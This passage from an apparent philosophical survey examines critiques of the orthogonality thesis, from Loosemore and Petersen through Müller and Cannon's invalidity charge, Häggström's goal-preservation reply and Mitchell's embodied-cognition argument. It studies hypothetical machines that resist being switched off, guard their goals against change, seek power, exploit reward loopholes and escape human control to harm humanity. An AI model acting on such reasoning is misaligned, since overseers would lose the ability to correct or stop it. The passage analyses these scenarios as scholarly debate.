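The comparison is not quite fair, because physicists can calculate that the chicken is extremely unlikely and nobody can do this for the paperclip machine. Goertzel's other points are more useful. He doubts that "level of intelligence" is well defined, since some kinds of intelligence may suit some kinds of goals better than others. He also points out that the minds we build will start from systems that people design, teach and use, so they will not be random draws from the space of possible minds.

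But the Interdependency Thesis doesn't specify which goals become more likely as intelligence increases, and they might not be ones we would like. Goertzel offers little evidence on this. At the end of the dialogue he admits that he cannot fully justify his strong intuition that an AI raised properly would turn out benevolent. He says much the same about his opponents' fears.

### Loosemore's contradictory machine

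The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a 2015 essay, makes what sounds like a much stronger charge, that the feared machines are "logically incoherent". His main example is the Maverick Nanny, a superintelligent AI that has the goal of making humans happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip by force. His argument goes roughly like this:

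1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, for example because its concepts are imprecise and it sometimes has to cut a search short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of an error, and the evidence for this is overwhelming.
3. It carries out the plan anyway, as if its conclusions could not be wrong.
4. So it knows that it is fallible and behaves as if it were infallible.
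5. A machine that ignored contradictions of this size would have done so throughout its development, and would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore insists that he holds machines only to ordinary standards of logical consistency and does not assume they share human values. But the idea of a machine that acts against what it knows need not be incoherent. Some gamblers know that the odds are against them and still bet as if they could not lose. The argument therefore depends on its fifth step, a claim about how minds develop. Loosemore himself concludes that we can dismiss the machines as "extremely implausible", which is weaker than calling them impossible.

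A commenter on the essay gave the usual reply. Suppose the programmers want the machine to be benevolent, but they program it to maximise some quantity, B001, that only roughly matches what they mean. The machine may understand perfectly well that they meant something else, but it will still maximise B001 because of its code. Its belief that the drip will increase B001 may also be true. Loosemore answered that this only repeats the story his essay criticises.

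The commenter seems to be right about a machine whose goal is B001. Loosemore's argument would hold for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, since that machine would be making a mistake about its own goal. It doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, whose goal is to make paperclips, whatever anyone intended.

His argument about architecture is more relevant. He says the feared machines have explicitly stated goals and calculate how well each outcome satisfies them. He prefers a design in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, with goals spread through the same machinery as thoughts. He says that no general intelligence of the first kind exists, while about seven billion people are examples of the second. If only the second kind can work, we can't assume that a mind has a separate place for its goal, as a satnav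 does. But minds of the second kind might still have strange goals, and Armstrong explicitly includes neural networks in his defence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) cites Loosemore and gives a newer version of the view that intelligence depends on values. Language models learn human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge, and Heylighen argues that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would face the *frame problem*, which is that there are far too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to evaluate. This is a good argument against a machine that calculates the best possible plan, but it is less clear why a paperclip machine couldn't use rules of thumb about what matters for making paperclips.

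### Petersen on learning what a paperclip is

Petersen argues that the paperclip machine would have to learn its goal, and that learning it could make the machine ethical. The goal "maximise paperclips" is badly underspecified. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, C-clamps, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap when used. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but not all of them.

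Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal if its standard for revising goals were coherence, the fit among all its beliefs and possible goals. The machine needs some standard, because otherwise the change is arbitrary and it has not learned anything. Meeting a standard would usually seem to be the machine's real final goal, but Petersen thinks coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something like this. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he seems to have improved his values and not just swapped them.

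The rest of the argument widens the range of goals that have to fit together. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it must take its descendants' goals into account too. Petersen adds that the same reasoning should apply to its predecessors, including its designers, so the machine will consider why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. The line between the designers' goals and other people's isn't sharp either. The machine therefore looks for a policy that fits everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just ethical reasoning.

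The backward step is the weakest. Natural selection shaped people in ways that spread their genes, and people who understand this still use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine could likewise know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without taking that as a reason to change its own goals.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, since the argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. For example, six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also allows an exception for goals so simple that a machine need not learn them. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that was enough to get a superintelligence started, then "we would still be in serious trouble".

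### Which of these claims conflict

Several of these writers seem to contradict one another but are discussing different grades of possibility.

| Claim | Grade of possibility |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal | Coherent |
| Armstrong: highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal could exist in our universe | Realisable |
| Bostrom: a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values | Likely |
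| Goertzel: in practice, some goals are much more probable than others at a given level of intelligence | Likely |
| Loosemore: a machine that ignores evidence of its own errors would not become superintelligent | Realisable, though he calls the machine incoherent |
| Petersen: a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal may well become ethical | Likely |

Goertzel's thesis and Bostrom's could both be true. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguments like Bostrom's are meant only to show that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. The post calls this a "very weak thesis" and "orthogonality" a poor name for it.

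Bostrom also remarks that simple goals would be easier to build in, and thinks a superintelligence that calculates pi is probably easier to build than a benevolent one. Goertzel disagrees and expects a superintelligence to abandon such a goal. Petersen partly disagrees with both. Unlike Bostrom, he considers even making paperclips a complicated goal. But calculating the decimals of pi needs no further specification, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine with that goal to become ethical, and on this point he is less reassuring than Goertzel.

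Armstrong and Petersen disagree about whether designers could stop a machine's goals from converging on ethical ones. Armstrong thinks that designers with immoral goals would program their AI not to care about morality and do everything they could to keep it that way. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone into paperclips, and argues that her machine might become ethical anyway, because it would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. Armstrong's designers may have less control than he assumes if a machine has to learn its goal in the way Petersen describes, but Petersen's argument gives no reason to expect an ethical machine if the scientist can specify the goal exactly.

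## The charge that two meanings of intelligence are combined, 2018 to 2021

Bostrom and Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in a narrow sense, meaning skill at reaching goals. Armstrong thought the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Some critics accepted the thesis in this narrow sense but doubted that a machine with only this kind of intelligence would be much of a threat. In the threat scenario, the machine also does science, persuades people and outwits governments, which the critics thought required a broader and more human kind of intelligence.

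### Three senses in one book

The 2018 forum post that doubted whether a reflective mind would keep paperclips as its only goal, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, opens a five-part sequence, James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence*. Fodor complains that Bostrom's 2014 book uses "intelligence" in three senses without settling on one:

- *human range*, the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform
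- *a single quantity*, a general mental effectiveness that one could measure on one scale, rather like IQ
- *planning skill*, which covers prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and is much the same as instrumental intelligence

A person could be intelligent in one sense but not the other. IQ tests mostly measure memory and reasoning with numbers, shapes and words, so someone could get a very high score and still be very bad at planning a holiday.

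Fodor then judges how plausible four parts of Bostrom's story are under each sense.

| Part of the story | Human range | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine rapidly makes itself more intelligent | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all the "superpowers" it needs | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
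| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor admits that the individual judgements are vague and subjective. The complaint is that no single sense makes all four parts likely.

Rapid self-improvement works best if intelligence is a single quantity. If a machine improves itself in proportion to how intelligent it already is, its growth compounds, and at 10 per cent a week it would be about 142 times as intelligent after a year. But if intelligence is a mixture of many skills, some of which help each other and some of which hinder each other, there may be no single quantity to compound.

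Bostrom's superpowers are intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine with the full range of human abilities has these almost by definition, because people can do them all. Skill at planning would help, but Fodor thinks the superpowers require much more.

The human range of abilities also includes reflecting on one's own goals, so Fodor thinks a machine with that range is highly unlikely to have an absurd goal. Bostrom therefore seems to need "intelligence" to mean the human range of abilities when he explains the machine's powers, but only skill at planning when he explains its goal.

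However, the list of human abilities supports the machine's powers much more directly than it counts against its goal. The list includes hacking, so a machine that can do everything on it can hack. As for goals, the list includes only the ability to examine them, so we need a further claim about what such examination does to a mind before we can conclude that the machine's goals will be sensible. Fodor says that reason and goals shape each other, but relies mostly on how unlikely the alternative seems.

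A reader of the post replied that a person can be well read, socially gifted and good at moral philosophy, and still want terrible things. The reader also expected that some people far more intelligent than the reader would like to cover the world with China, America, Christianity or Islam, and that no amount of reflection would change their minds.

People such as gifted nationalists show that reflection does not guarantee good goals. They are weaker evidence that reflection can leave someone with an absurd goal, because a nationalist's goal is still recognisably human and presumably one of several. But the reader took the paperclips to stand for alien goals in general, many of which are less silly. A machine that concluded after deep reflection that existence is bad on balance, and set about ending life, would be doing philosophy and would still be a danger to us.

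Some human evidence supports the other side. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), repeats Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had reason to oppose Hitler regardless of their intelligence.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

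The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a similar charge more formally. They reconstruct the standard argument for the danger of AI as follows:

1. We can realistically expect superintelligent AI, and people would not be able to control it. (They call this the *singularity claim*.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
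3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but of different things. They understand the singularity claim as being about *general intelligence*, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including reflection on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. They mark the two senses with the indices g and i:

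1. We can realistically expect superintelligent(g) AI, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent(g,i) AI poses an existential risk.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This argument is invalid because it changes the meaning of a word halfway through. The same mistake would let someone conclude that a white piano is easy to carry, because light things are easy to carry and a white piano is light in colour.

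Müller and Cannon answer a possible objection, that whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence because general intelligence includes it. They say the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general intelligence. Similarly, singing a song includes carrying a tune, and you can carry any tune with your mouth closed, but you can't sing the words that way.

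Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would make the argument valid, but Müller and Cannon think one of the premises then fails. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing. A superintelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance should be able to question its goals too.

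If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is the problem. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was instrumentally superhuman at Go but posed no threat, because it had no information about anything except the board. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence could exist, but doubt that it could be an existential risk without becoming more general.

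### Soldiers, generals and a murderous Go machine

They explain this doubt with the idea of a *frame*, which is what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. For a chess program, the frame is the chessboard. An adult playing chess with a small child can step outside that frame, remember that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that threatened humanity would have to be more like the general. Even a robot that realises it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off is thinking about more than coffee. They ask why a robot that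 can think that far beyond its task would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals.

The general is a poor example for Müller and Cannon's argument, because she changes only her intermediate goals and wants to win the war throughout. A general who concluded that the war was unjust and went home would be a better example, but a wide frame alone would not be enough to change her mind. The chess example has a similar problem. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* (2021), where Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers of the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that another parent might step outside the game, decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

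Another reader offered AIXI-tl, the computable relative of AIXI, as a counterexample. It is superintelligent, and its goal is perfectly stable. Someone objected that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that an agent can do this and still keep them. That is correct, but the example does show that pursuing a goal intelligently and questioning it are distinct abilities. AIXI-tl can take anything in its environment into account if this helps it get reward, but nothing in its design lets it question the reward. Nobody could run it in our universe, so it shows only that the idea of such an agent is coherent.

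Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved Go machine, and list fourteen thoughts that it might have. In the usual story it can have four: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. It can't have the other ten, which include the thoughts that stabbing a person hurts them, that it is better to keep promises than to break them, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between the two groups arbitrary.

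Some of the ten thoughts would be useful to a machine that cared only about Go. It would do better with consistent goals, and it would have reason to keep promises to anyone whose help it might need again. For the others, one LessWrong reader suggested imagining yourself in the machine's position. In the reader's story, you know for certain that you are in a simulation, that the people around you feel nothing, and that everyone you love is in a secret prison. The prisoners will go free if white wins a certain game of Go and be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe and stab people to make white win, and you would dismiss the thought that winning by bribery is dishonourable. The reader admits that the story needs the prisoners because its audience is human. The story therefore shows how a mind could understand all fourteen thoughts and act on only a few, but it doesn't show that a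 mind could care only about Go.

### Why a machine might keep its goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He considered four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised and found implausible: a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones.

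Häggström rules out inability, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can do. He also rules out revising a goal without acting on the new one, since in the theory of AI a goal just is what an agent acts to achieve. Whether the machine would often reflect on its final goal is an open question that may depend on its design. But he does not expect it to revise the goal, for the following reason:

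1. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible asks itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.
2. To answer, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. It will make more paperclips if it goes on wanting paperclips than if it starts wanting healthy wetlands.
5. It therefore keeps its goal.

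Bostrom used this *goal-preservation argument* for a machine with a definite goal structure. Dung gives a human example. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to let that desire change, because you might end up playing for the other side.

The argument allows exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and reads its code. If the machine refuses to adopt this goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine rewrites its goal because refusing would leave roughly zero paperclips.

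The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. This is more or less true by definition, but it doesn't tell us how many intelligent machines would keep their original goals. Häggström later conceded that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

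The argument also covers only changes that an agent chooses. Müller notes in *Philosophy of AI*, a later survey chapter, that our preferences are not under our voluntary control. You can wish you did not want the meatballs and still want them. Goals can presumably also change against an agent's wishes, as when someone slowly loses interest in the piano. Under the goal-preservation argument, then, a machine has a motive to protect its goal but not necessarily the means. A very capable machine might find the means, although one of the LessWrong readers thought unstable goals were probably the default because it is difficult to keep a goal fixed through repeated self-improvement.

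Goal preservation, survival and resources are among the things that almost any agent supposedly has reason to want. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI will seek power. If that is right, a machine could have a stable and peculiar goal without posing the danger that Bostrom describes.

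### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström denies that general intelligence contains anything beyond instrumental intelligence. In the Mount Kebnekaise story, all of the machine's reasoning serves its goal of making paperclips, even the reasoning that leads it to give them up. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. On this view, intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls this the "instrumentality thesis" and describes it as a widespread assumption in discussions of AGI.

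Häggström may be right that every ability can serve a goal, but using an ability to serve a goal can also change the goal. A student might read Tolstoy only to pass an exam and finish with different ideas about how to live. Whether reading would affect a machine in this way depends on how the machine works, and we can't tell just from knowing that the reading serves a goal.

Häggström's answer to the fourteen thoughts is more convincing. He says "accessible" could mean either that the machine can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, but it need not accept every one, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese.

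| Thought | Can the Go machine consider it? | Would it accept it, according to Häggström? |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if I am turned off | Yes | Yes |
| The Moon is made of green cheese | Yes | No, because it is false |
| Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal | Yes | No, if "utility" means games of Go won |
| Killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments more often than not killing them | Yes | Yes, but it does not care about the Ten Commandments |
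| Killing all humans is objectively wrong | Yes | Perhaps, if there are objective moral truths |

The entry on utility depends on the machine having its own meaning for the word. A machine that spoke English well would know that people are not talking about Go when they call killing bad. The entry on the Ten Commandments suits Häggström's purposes better because the machine understands the claim as people mean it, agrees with it and carries on.

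### Understanding a value without holding it

Häggström's reply works only if a mind can understand human values without sharing them. In one sense this is possible, because people often do it. A teetotaller can learn to choose wines her guests will enjoy, and a historian can explain a holy war without endorsing it.

It is harder to say whether a mind could agree that something is wrong and be completely unmoved. Philosophers call such a person an *amoralist*. People with psychopathy may be real examples. Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), cite research suggesting that they can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling motivated by them.

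Some philosophers deny that amoralists make real moral judgements. The strong form of *moral internalism* holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't mean a superintelligence which understood morality would have to care about it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what judgements will cause. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no motivation to follow it. The internalist would say only that the professor doesn't sincerely believe the advice, or perhaps lacks the relevant concepts.

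The same applies to a machine that writes "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. If strong internalism is true, the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, but it still killed everyone. So the description "understands ethics completely and is never moved by it" may contain a contradiction, which we can avoid by describing what the machine does. A machine that answers every ethical question as well as someone who understood ethics completely, and never acts on the answers, seems coherent.

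An immoral superintelligence might still be hard to build. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations have a common root. If they do, it would be hard to remove the moral learning without damaging the rest. Railton claims only that systems might acquire both kinds of sensitivity together by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

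The human examples also don't include anyone who learnt what human values are while caring only about paperclips. The teetotaller and the historian have many values of their own, and a person with psychopathy still wants things like money, comfort and admiration. Sloman's encapsulation suggests how a mind could represent a goal without adopting it, but nobody has shown that a mind with only one goal could learn enough about people in this way.

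The orthogonality thesis allows a machine to understand ethics perfectly without caring about it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the behaviour of robots, reports that a model understands ethics and human intentions, and takes this as a challenge to the thesis. This treats understanding as if it implied caring, which is an easy mistake to make without noticing.

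Myers and Everett found the same tendency in the general public, in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, 362 people read about a sudden increase in the intelligence of either an AI or a man called Tom. The researchers told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. People still expected the more intelligent agent to be more concerned about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The expected increase in concern was about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

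The participants may have had sensible reasons, such as knowing that companies try to make their AIs behave well, but many apparently drew a conclusion about motives from a definition that doesn't include them. We should therefore be wary of relying on Fodor's intuition that a reflective machine is extraordinarily unlikely to want only paperclips, even if it turns out to be right.

### If there are moral facts

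Häggström accepts one serious gap in his reply. A superintelligence might drop its paperclip goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the machine has a standard other than its current goal for judging goals, and the goal-preservation argument fails.

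The existence of objective moral truths would not by itself make a machine act on them. One of the LessWrong readers was a moral realist who accepted the orthogonality thesis and saw no conflict between the two, because a machine could discover that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

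Häggström's third condition is stronger than the internalism Dung discusses, since it says that the agent will act. If we add it to the Tall Order, the paperclip machine does give up its goal, but then we need a reason to believe the condition. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align itself with objective values, whatever its designers want. But the paper also notes that moral agents can break moral rules, which is why we praise and blame them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) claims only that the strongest forms of moral realism would contradict the orthogonality thesis.

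The Tall Order would not necessarily save us either. Bostrom considered the possibility that the one true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that humans and other animals keep the Milky Way and that the other hundred billion or so galaxies be used to create pleasure.

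Müller and Cannon considered repairing the standard argument with the opposite assumption, that no goal is better than any other. Reflection could then never improve a goal, and the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. They objected that defenders neither state nor justify this assumption, and that on this view we could not discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls the second objection a straw man, since he is sceptical about moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day.

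He thinks that uncertainty about the Tall Order reduces the risk from AI without removing it. For example, suppose that there is a 30 per cent chance that it holds, and that AI would then be safe. If the risk of extinction is otherwise 10 per cent, it falls to 7 per cent. (The 30 per cent is only for illustration, but Häggström's own estimate of the risk over the next hundred years is somewhere around 10 per cent.)

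There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, at Armstrong's suggestion, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. Between these, there might be several possible endpoints. One LessWrong reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who never change sides as they become more intelligent, because their loyalties came from history rather than argument. Designers would then have some choice about where a machine's goals end up, but less than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

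### From validity to separability

Müller and Cannon concluded that nobody had yet given a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk, though they acknowledged that they might be wrong about this. They did not claim that there is no such risk. In the LessWrong discussion, they also accepted that the argument might need to say only that a superintelligence *could* be out of control, not that it *would* be. They then restated its main premise to say that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals.

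This version no longer changes the meaning of a word halfway through, so the charge of invalidity doesn't apply. It could even replace "superintelligent" with the abilities a machine would need to escape human control, such as engineering, planning and persuasion. The machine also doesn't need to be able to have *any* goal, because a single disastrous one would be enough. Only one part of Müller and Cannon's objection remains, the doubt that a machine could have those abilities without also revising its goals. That doubt is about whether two traits can be separated, which can't be settled by defining intelligence.

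Dung thinks critics have not addressed this question. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, they would have to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. Presumably they could also show that certain abilities reliably produce certain goals, as Tolstoy might in the student. Heylighen offers the kind of argument Dung asks for. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. But a machine did not evolve, and someone else can decide what it learns.

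Dung also offers some evidence for the thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at scoring highly. Developers can train even large and sophisticated models to maximise something as simple as the score in a video game. If the scoring has a loophole, the system may exploit it with great skill, for example by moving in circles for ever to collect points. Developers can use almost any reward function, although one that gives rewards too rarely may not teach the system anything.

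Dung takes the further step of saying that the reward function determines what the system wants, but only on a thin notion of goals, in which having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern. He adds that the reasoning may not extend to systems trained in other ways. He also leaves open whether almost any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. A system can collect points in a video game without learning diplomacy, and one rewarded only for making paperclips might not learn it either.

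## Whether human mental capacities can be separated

Dung wants critics of the orthogonality thesis to show that certain abilities require certain goals. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell looks for connections of roughly this kind in psychology and neuroscience. In her 2021 paper, she describes four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

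### Mitchell's fourth fallacy

Mitchell prefers *embodied cognition*, the theory that thinking depends on the systems we use to perceive, move and feel. It contrasts with a view many psychologists adopted in the mid-twentieth century, that the mind is a kind of computer and the body does little more than handle its input and output. She argues that emotions and the "irrational" biases of social life help make intelligence possible, though people usually regard them as obstacles to it. On her account, human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense.

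Mitchell then criticises the paperclip machine and a similar example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent climate-control system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks the machines in these stories have superhuman intelligence and the speed and precision of a computer, but lack basic common sense. She objects that "Nothing in our knowledge of psychology or neuroscience supports" the possibility of separating pure rationality from our emotions and cultural biases.

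Her claim that human capacities are integrated is about people, but her conclusion that these stories rest on flawed intuitions is about machines. At the end of the paper she asks how far we can disentangle emotions, goals, biases and bodies from the rest of cognition, and she calls the question open, so she does not claim that such machines are impossible. Her argument resembles van Inwagen's about transparent iron, because both hold that people who imagine a thing have not thereby given us a reason to think it possible. But nobody has found transparent iron, whereas many people lack some human capacities and keep others. If any of them show the right kind of separation, it is too strong to say that we have no reason to think the machine possible.

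### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

Legg and Hutter noted that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this easily measured kind of integration the *positive manifold*. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) traces the finding to Charles Spearman's 1904 report. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, researchers have since replicated it many times in different cultures and populations.

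Spearman argued that scores on different mental tests correlate because every test draws on one general factor, *g*, which he thought of as mental energy. Others proposed that each test uses many small mental processes, and that different tests share some of them. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) suggested that abilities help each other grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child use that memory more efficiently.

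They compare the mind to a lake. Suppose that lakes with cleaner water also have more kinds of fish and healthier plants. The water, fish and plants may be good for one another, so a biologist need not conclude that some general quality of the lake produces all three.

In their model, each ability grows according to this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
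- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, which depends on things like the size and speed of the brain systems involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and Σ adds up the help from all the other abilities.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and each adds half its level to the other.

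| | Reasoning limit (K) | Vocabulary limit (K) | Final reasoning | Final vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ann, if she had never learnt any words | 10 | – | 10 | 0 |

Ben ends up better than Ann at both reasoning and vocabulary, although they have the same limit for reasoning. In a large group of people like Ann and Ben, the two abilities would correlate even if there were no general factor and the limits were unrelated.

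There is some evidence for this kind of help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. The mutual-support model explained the changes better than a general factor did. However, the researchers did not teach anybody extra words, so something else might have caused both gains. The correlations themselves are harder to use as evidence for *g*. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes the argument that any set of positively correlated tests will support a general-factor model, whether or not the factor exists.

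None of these explanations implies that reasoning requires vocabulary. In the example, Ann would reason less well if she had never learnt any words, but she would still reason. The correlations show how abilities vary together across people, which doesn't establish that one ability depends on another. People with long arms also tend to have long legs, but someone who loses a leg still has both arms. The tests measure abilities such as memory and reasoning, but not whether someone has emotions or a sense of self, so the positive manifold supports only part of Mitchell's view.

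### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence that reason depends on emotion comes from patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes one such patient, E.V.R. His memory was intact, and he got perfect scores on a card-sorting test that involves working out changing rules. He also solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as other people when an examiner described them to him. But in his own life he kept making decisions that were bad for him, and he did not learn from them.

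Bechara and colleagues wanted a laboratory test for this problem, so they gave people $2,000 in play money and asked them to choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card from decks A and B paid $100, and every card from C and D paid $50, but some cards also carried a penalty. Ten cards from A or B paid $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D paid $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. The players knew none of this at the start.

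The 44 healthy players and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six patients like him kept going back to A and B. E.V.R. took the test three more times over the following months and never improved.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, explained this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. He proposed that bodily reactions, such as a bad feeling in the stomach, mark options as good or bad and so guide our choices, sometimes before we know why. A follow-up, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997), measured how much players' skin sweated. Healthy players sweated more just before choosing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that without such reactions to guide people,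 knowledge may not be enough for good decisions. If so, a mind without emotion might be able to pass an exam on decision-making but still make bad decisions.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players made good choices before they knew why. The original researchers had asked broad questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and asked another 20 to rate each deck and estimate its gains and losses, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. When students in the second group chose well, they could nearly always report something that would justify the choice. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

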